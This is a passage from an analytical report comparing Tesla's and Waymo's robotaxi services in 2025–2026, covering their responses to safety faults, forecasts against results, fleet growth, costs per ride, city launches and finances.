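These points explain why Tesla's list is short, but they don't show that its cars drive well. A small fleet has had little chance to meet rare events, so any fault it has shown is probably frequent. If a dozen cars each drove 100 miles a day, Tesla's fleet covered only about 5,000 miles in the four days before Techdirt's article. Invited fans were filming many of the rides, so outsiders saw a larger share of the mistakes than they would later. Tesla has changed its software several times since, so the early videos, though good evidence about June 2025, are weak evidence about December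 2026.

### How the companies responded

The number of known faults depends heavily on how many miles the cars drive and how faults are reported, so it helps to look at what a company does after it finds one. The most useful measure is how long its cars keep facing the same situation before the company fixes the fault or stops sending them into that situation.

Waymo's record of promptly limiting service after safety problems is mixed. It limited driving near floods on the day of the incident, and it restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered the work zone in May. With school buses, it continued normal service while its engineers worked on the software, and the last car was updated 56 days after the first known case. It could have kept its cars away from bus routes for a few hours each school day, much as it later did with flood-prone roads.

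Waymo's response in the autumn of 2026 is harder to defend. The first of the new freeway incidents happened on or soon after October 1, but according to public accounts, Waymo halted freeway rides only after the DMV acted on November 11. Eight incidents over five weeks may have looked less alarming than seven in one night, but by then Waymo knew that one set of repairs had already failed to fix the fault.

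Tesla's response is hard to assess because so little of it is public. It kept employees in most of its cars for more than a year, which limited the harm that unknown faults could do. But it hasn't published an account like the one Waymo gave of the August 2025 Waymo release, in which Waymo explained what change caused the error and when the last car received the fix. NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026) reported the opening of a separate inquiry into the Cybercab, and Tesla's entire answer to that inquiry is confidential.

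Waymo is legally required to report safety defects, so its recall filings aren't purely a sign of openness. But they let outsiders check whether a fix worked, and in two cases the filings showed that it hadn't. A company that corrected the same faults through routine software updates, without filing recalls, would have a shorter recall list, and outsiders couldn't check its repairs.

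## Have the companies' forecasts been a good guide, and which approach could grow faster?

Neither company's forecasts have been a good guide to dates. Tesla fell short of its boldest forecast by a factor of more than 15, and Waymo will probably end 2026 with 50 to 70 percent of the weekly rides it predicted. Tesla is now adding cars faster than Waymo, and at their recent rates it would have the larger fleet by late summer 2027. But neither company seems to be short of cars now, so factory output may not decide which service grows faster.

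### Forecasts against results

| Company | Forecast | Due | Result at the due date | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Service available to half the US population | End of 2025 | Two areas, with an employee in every car | Nine cities, in metropolitan areas with about 12 percent of the population |
| Tesla | No safety drivers in much of Austin | End of 2025 | Employees still on all public rides | None reported since August 2026 |
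| Tesla | Service in Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas | End of June 2026 | Two open | Five open |
| Tesla | "Volume production" of the Cybercab begins | During 2026 | Not yet due | Over 1,100 registered in Texas |
| Waymo | Groundwork for service in over 20 more cities | End of 2026 | Not yet due | Nine opened, 15 more US cities listed as next |
| Waymo | Service in Washington, Detroit, Las Vegas, San Diego and Denver | End of 2026 | Not yet due | Three open |
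| Waymo | One million paid rides a week | End of 2026 | Not yet due | Probably 550,000 to 700,000 |

Musk made the first forecast in July 2025, when he said the network would grow at a "hyper-exponential rate", according to The Standard. At the end of that year Tesla served Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, which have about 10 million people, or 3 percent of the US population. Many of them lived outside Tesla's zones. Waymo would also have missed the target by a wide margin. Its 15 areas today hold under a quarter of the population, even counting all their suburbs.

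Tesla's forecast of seven metropolitan areas, from a January 2026 investor presentation, was much closer. Dallas and Houston opened on time, Miami opened three days late, and Tampa and Orlando opened about three weeks late. Phoenix and Las Vegas had still not opened in November. They are the only two outside Texas and Florida, the states where Tesla needs the least permission to operate.

Tesla made the change it had forecast in Austin, but months late. It also began volume production of the Cybercab in 2026, as it had promised in October 2025, according to Axios' *Tesla posts record revenue but profit falls short*. So Musk's forecasts have usually been right about what Tesla would try to do, but too optimistic about when and on what scale.

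Tesla's current forecasts warrant the same skepticism. On its October 2026 earnings call, Tesla predicted that customers' own cars would drive unsupervised by the middle of 2027. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, noted that the usual answer to when this would happen had been "end of next year" for a decade. Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, said on the same call that the company was trying to deliver Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026, a target it could meet by delivering a handful of cars. At the shareholder meeting on December 3, Musk said Tesla would sell "a few" that month and more in 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

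Waymo's city target is hard to judge because it was loosely worded. In its February funding announcement, *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), Waymo spoke of "laying the groundwork" in over 20 additional cities, including Tokyo and London. It has since opened nine areas and listed 15 more American cities as next, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. Waymo has met the target if listing a city counts as groundwork, but it has met less than half of it if "additional cities" means cities where people can ride.

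Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, gave a more specific forecast that month. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reported that the company expected to begin service in five named cities during the year. Waymo has since opened in Las Vegas, San Diego and Denver. It has driverless test cars but no public riders in Detroit, and no service in Washington. Its three out of five is similar to Tesla's five out of seven, although Waymo still has a few weeks left.

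Mawakana also said Waymo would exceed a million paid rides a week by the end of the year. Two months earlier, Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) had described the company only as "on a path" to that number. Going from 400,000 rides a week in early February to a million by the end of December required growth of about 9 percent a month. Waymo kept up that pace until late April, when it passed 500,000. The forecast was reasonable when Waymo made it, but growth since late April has been only 1 to 5 percent a month, if the forecasting site FutureSearch's range of 550,000 to 700,000 weekly rides is right.

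### Why investors expect Tesla to grow faster

Tesla's supporters argue that a company should build a cheap car first and a taxi network second. Cameras cost less than lidar, Tesla has its own factories, and its software learns general driving skills instead of relying on a detailed map of each city. Before the Austin launch, Musk called the software "a general solution that works anywhere", in contrast to Waymo's city-by-city approach. Supporters see the first thousand cars as the hard part because, once the software is good enough, Tesla can send it to every new car and perhaps to hundreds of thousands that customers already own.

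The best evidence so far for this argument came in autumn 2026. According to Hale, Cybercab registrations in Texas rose from 67 on September 22 to 1,107 in late November, with about a quarter of that total, 285, added on November 26 alone. That jump suggests that Tesla registers cars in batches, so the average weekly increase depends on the end date chosen. Even without that day, Tesla registered more Cybercabs in nine weeks than Waymo added cars in the five months between its June and November recall filings.

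Kothari also points out that Tesla reached 10 million autonomous miles in less than 18 months, while Waymo took ten years. The comparison favors Tesla because Waymo began in 2009, before much of the technology existed. Tesla's total may also include supervised miles, though most of Waymo's early miles had test drivers too. At its November pace, Waymo drives 10 million miles in under two weeks.

### How much a cheap car is worth

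Tesla put the Cybercab on sale in November for $29,990, plus a compulsory "Autonomy Subscription" of $299 a month, according to Klender (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*. The best available figure for a Waymo is an estimate of $75,000 for the new Ojai van, reported by the investor site Rallies in *Alphabet Guides $180B CapEx After 31% EPS Gain*. Neither number is a true manufacturing cost. Tesla may price the Cybercab below cost to build demand, and the Ojai estimate comes from a weak source.

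If both numbers are roughly right, the difference can be converted into a cost per ride. A car driving 150 miles a day for five years would cover about 274,000 miles.

- Ojai: $75,000 ÷ 274,000 = about 27 cents a mile
- Cybercab: $29,990 ÷ 274,000 = about 11 cents a mile
- Difference: about 16 cents a mile

Waymo drove about 8.2 miles per ride in California in the third quarter, including empty miles. At that ratio, the cheaper car saves about $1.35 a ride.

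Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Waymo's revenue was running at $284 million a year at the end of 2025 and $355 million in February 2026. That is roughly $12 to $17 a ride, depending on which weekly ride count is matched with which revenue figure. Tesla's saving on the car would be about a tenth of this, which is a real advantage in a business with thin margins, but cleaning, charging, insurance and remote staff could easily matter more.

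The saving matters more when a company is raising money for a very large fleet. A hundred thousand cars would cost about $3 billion at the Cybercab's price and $7.5 billion at the Ojai's. If customers buy the cars, Tesla needs even less capital. For now, though, the cars would be hard for owners to use without Tesla's help. Musk said in December that Tesla staff move stuck vehicles remotely and that the software for owners to do this wasn't finished, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported.

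Waymo's costs are also falling. The Ojai has 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radars, 42 percent fewer sensors than its predecessor, according to Rallies. Waymo had about 300 Ojais in commercial service in August, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026), so most of its fleet was still modified Jaguars. The Ojai has four seats to the Cybercab's two, which narrows the cost gap for groups and families.

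### How quickly each company enters a city

If Tesla's software really works anywhere, Tesla should be able to open cities faster than Waymo. The dates so far don't clearly show this.

| Company | City | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Nashville | First runs with nobody at the wheel | First public riders | About two months |
| Waymo | San Diego, Las Vegas | First test drives | First public riders | About a year and a half, with launch preparations taking under a year |
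| Waymo | Detroit | Start of launch preparations | Not yet open | About a year so far |
| Waymo | Dallas | First public riders | Open to everyone | Six months |
| Tesla | Dallas, Houston | Plan announced to investors | First public riders, with staff in some cars | Three months |
| Tesla | Austin | First public rides, with monitors | No monitors reported | About 14 months |

Tesla looks faster on opening dates partly because it admits the public while some cars still have employees in them. Waymo now completes that stage before it admits the public. Tesla also didn't announce when it began testing in Dallas or Houston, so its three-month figure may leave out earlier preparation.

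The number of openings is a fairer measure. Waymo opened service in nine metropolitan areas between early February and mid-September 2026. Tesla opened six new driverless ones between mid-April and mid-November, counting Dallas and Fort Worth as one. Waymo was therefore slightly faster, though it had far more staff and experience in running taxis.

In July Tesla's executives attributed the pace of their rollout to differing local rules and to problems they wanted to fix in a small fleet. That explanation is compatible with the claim that the software is general, because a car might drive equally well in Houston and Phoenix while the company still needed permission, charging sites, cleaners and a plan for the fire department in each. But if those tasks determine how fast Tesla expands, software that works anywhere saves less time than Tesla's supporters expected. Barclays analysts wrote that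 month that Tesla's perceived advantage was its "ability to scale more rapidly", while many investors had come to see its rollout as slow, The Standard reported.

How fast Waymo can expand depends on the same things. Mawakana said it could go from mapping a city to paid rides within months, but that progress was much slower where a city or state lacked rules for robotaxis. In New York City, for example, Waymo has a permit to test with a human operator, but no rules exist for a fully driverless service, so better software wouldn't allow either company to launch one there.

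### Miles now depend on cars

Elluswamy defended Tesla's small fleet in July by saying that its miles were growing exponentially and that people found this hard to grasp in the early stages. The miles have since grown about 16 to 20 percent a week, which supports his claim of exponential growth.

At those rates, Tesla's cars drove between 1.1 and 1.7 million miles in the week before the December announcement. For the 1,300 cars on Robotaxi Tracker's list, that is 120 to 185 miles per car each day, not far from Waymo's November average of about 190. The tracker misses some cars, so the true average may be lower. Even so, Tesla has probably already gained most of the growth it can get from driving each car more, and must add cars to keep growing.

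Tesla registered about 115 Cybercabs a week in the autumn, while Waymo added about 28 cars a week between June and November. If Tesla starts with 1,300 cars and Waymo with 4,488, and both rates stay the same, Tesla would catch up in about 37 weeks, or by late August 2027.

Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. That would require adding about 270 cars a week, nearly ten times its recent pace and more than twice Tesla's. Its progress toward an earlier goal suggests some caution. Waymo reportedly wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, according to Stumpf in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, but was 3,500 short in mid-November. These goals came from people familiar with the plans rather than from a public promise, but they deserve the same scrutiny as Tesla's.

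Tesla's long-range goals are much further away. Musk's pay package includes a target of one million robotaxis in operation, and he has talked of two million Cybercabs in the United States. At its present output of 115 a week, Tesla would take about 167 years to build a million. It would build more factories and sell cars to customers long before then, so the calculation shows little except that present output isn't evidence that Tesla will reach the target.

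### The case for Waymo

Waymo's supporters point first to its safety record. It has carried the public without an employee in the car since 2020, and outside researchers have confirmed that its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That record helps Waymo defend itself after a bad crash and make its case to regulators in new states. Waymo also has experience running a taxi service at a scale Tesla hasn't reached.

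Waymo was more pointed in August 2026, when it called the attempt to develop driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit", meaning a peak that looks like the top until the climber reaches it. Driver assistance can similarly look nearly finished to an owner who rarely has to step in. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, read the phrase as an attack on Tesla, which Waymo didn't name.

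Tesla has since weakened the strongest version of this argument by running hundreds of cars without employees on board, using software derived from its driver assistance. The weaker version still holds, because Tesla's driverless cars have covered too few miles to show that they are as safe as human drivers. If they prove to be, Waymo's caution will have slowed its growth, but if they don't, regulators could stop Tesla's growth in a week, as California did with Cruise.

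Waymo's head start doesn't protect it from setbacks either. It still can't use freeways in California, and it has suspended freeway rides elsewhere. A larger fleet also makes every software fault more visible.

### Waymo's slowdown in California

California is Waymo's largest market and the best place to see whether its growth lasts. The first of four analyses of that growth in Hubbard's newsletter found it already slowing in the first quarter of 2026, before the summer dip. September's record was only modestly above the spring level.

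Waymo may have more cars than riders need at its current prices in the places it serves. If so, another 15,000 cars won't bring a proportional increase in rides unless prices fall or the service area grows. That would also be bad for Tesla, because cheap cars are less of an advantage when demand limits growth. It would help Tesla only if lower costs allowed lower fares that attracted new riders.

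The dip may instead be temporary, caused by the freeway pause and preparations for expansion. Hubbard found that the area Waymo reports on to the state grew from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 in 18 counties after the state approved its expansion. Waymo is allowed to operate throughout this area but doesn't yet cover all of it, so it has plenty of room to grow.

New cities can't replace California quickly, because most start with only dozens of cars, by the estimates that Herger reproduced.

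### Revenue, losses and who pays for growth

Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of a division called Other Bets, which also includes internet services and several other businesses. In the third quarter of 2026 the division had revenue of $372 million, up 8 percent from a year earlier, and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion, according to Hong.

By a rough estimate, Waymo brought in about $75 million to $125 million that quarter, or a fifth to a third of the division's revenue. This assumes that its 4.08 million rides in California were 56 to 66 percent of its national total, which would be 6.2 to 7.3 million rides, and that it earned $12 to $17 a ride. A share of that size would help explain why the division's revenue rose by only 8 percent when Waymo's rides in California rose by 53 percent.

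Dividing the whole loss by those rides gives about $280 to $330 a ride. Waymo's loss per ride is at most that much, because other businesses caused part of the total. The total also includes spending on engineers, new vehicles and cities that haven't opened, which wouldn't rise with each additional passenger. The figure therefore doesn't show whether an ordinary ride in San Francisco covers its own costs, which would matter most for growth.

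Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in October, its first debt. That $21 billion would cover about two and a half years of losses at the third-quarter rate, even if Waymo accounted for the division's entire loss. Buying another 15,500 cars at $75,000 each would cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the loan. But Waymo must repay the loan even if it attracts too few riders, so borrowing increases the financial risk of running empty cars.

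Tesla doesn't appear to publish the revenue or losses of its robotaxi service, so outsiders can't tell which service is closer to making a profit. In July, Tesla's shares traded at more than 166 times expected earnings, largely on hopes for robotaxis and humanoid robots, according to The Standard. A high share price makes it easier to raise money but also gives Tesla a reason to announce ambitious timelines.

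### What would settle the argument

| What to watch | Would favor Tesla | Would favor Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix and Las Vegas | Tesla opens both without drivers in early 2027 | Tesla remains in Texas and Florida |
| The Cybercab in service | Sightings rise along with registrations | Hundreds of registered cars stay unseen |
| NHTSA's inquiry into the Cybercab | The agency accepts Tesla's certification | Tesla needs an exemption, with its limit of 2,500 cars a year |
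| Customers' own Teslas | Some drive unsupervised by mid-2027 | The date slips again |
| Waymo's next recall filings | The fleet stays near 4,500 | The fleet approaches 8,000 |
| California's next quarterly data | Waymo's rides stay flat and its cars run emptier | Rides grow and the empty share falls |
| Injury crashes as Tesla moves into busier areas | The rate stays at or below that of human drivers | The rate rises above it |

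Phoenix would be an especially useful test because Tesla named it as a 2026 target and Waymo has operated there longer than anywhere else. Success there would also show that Tesla can expand beyond the two states where all its driverless growth has taken place. A permit for driverless service in California would be even stronger evidence, because Tesla would have to submit its test results to the state.
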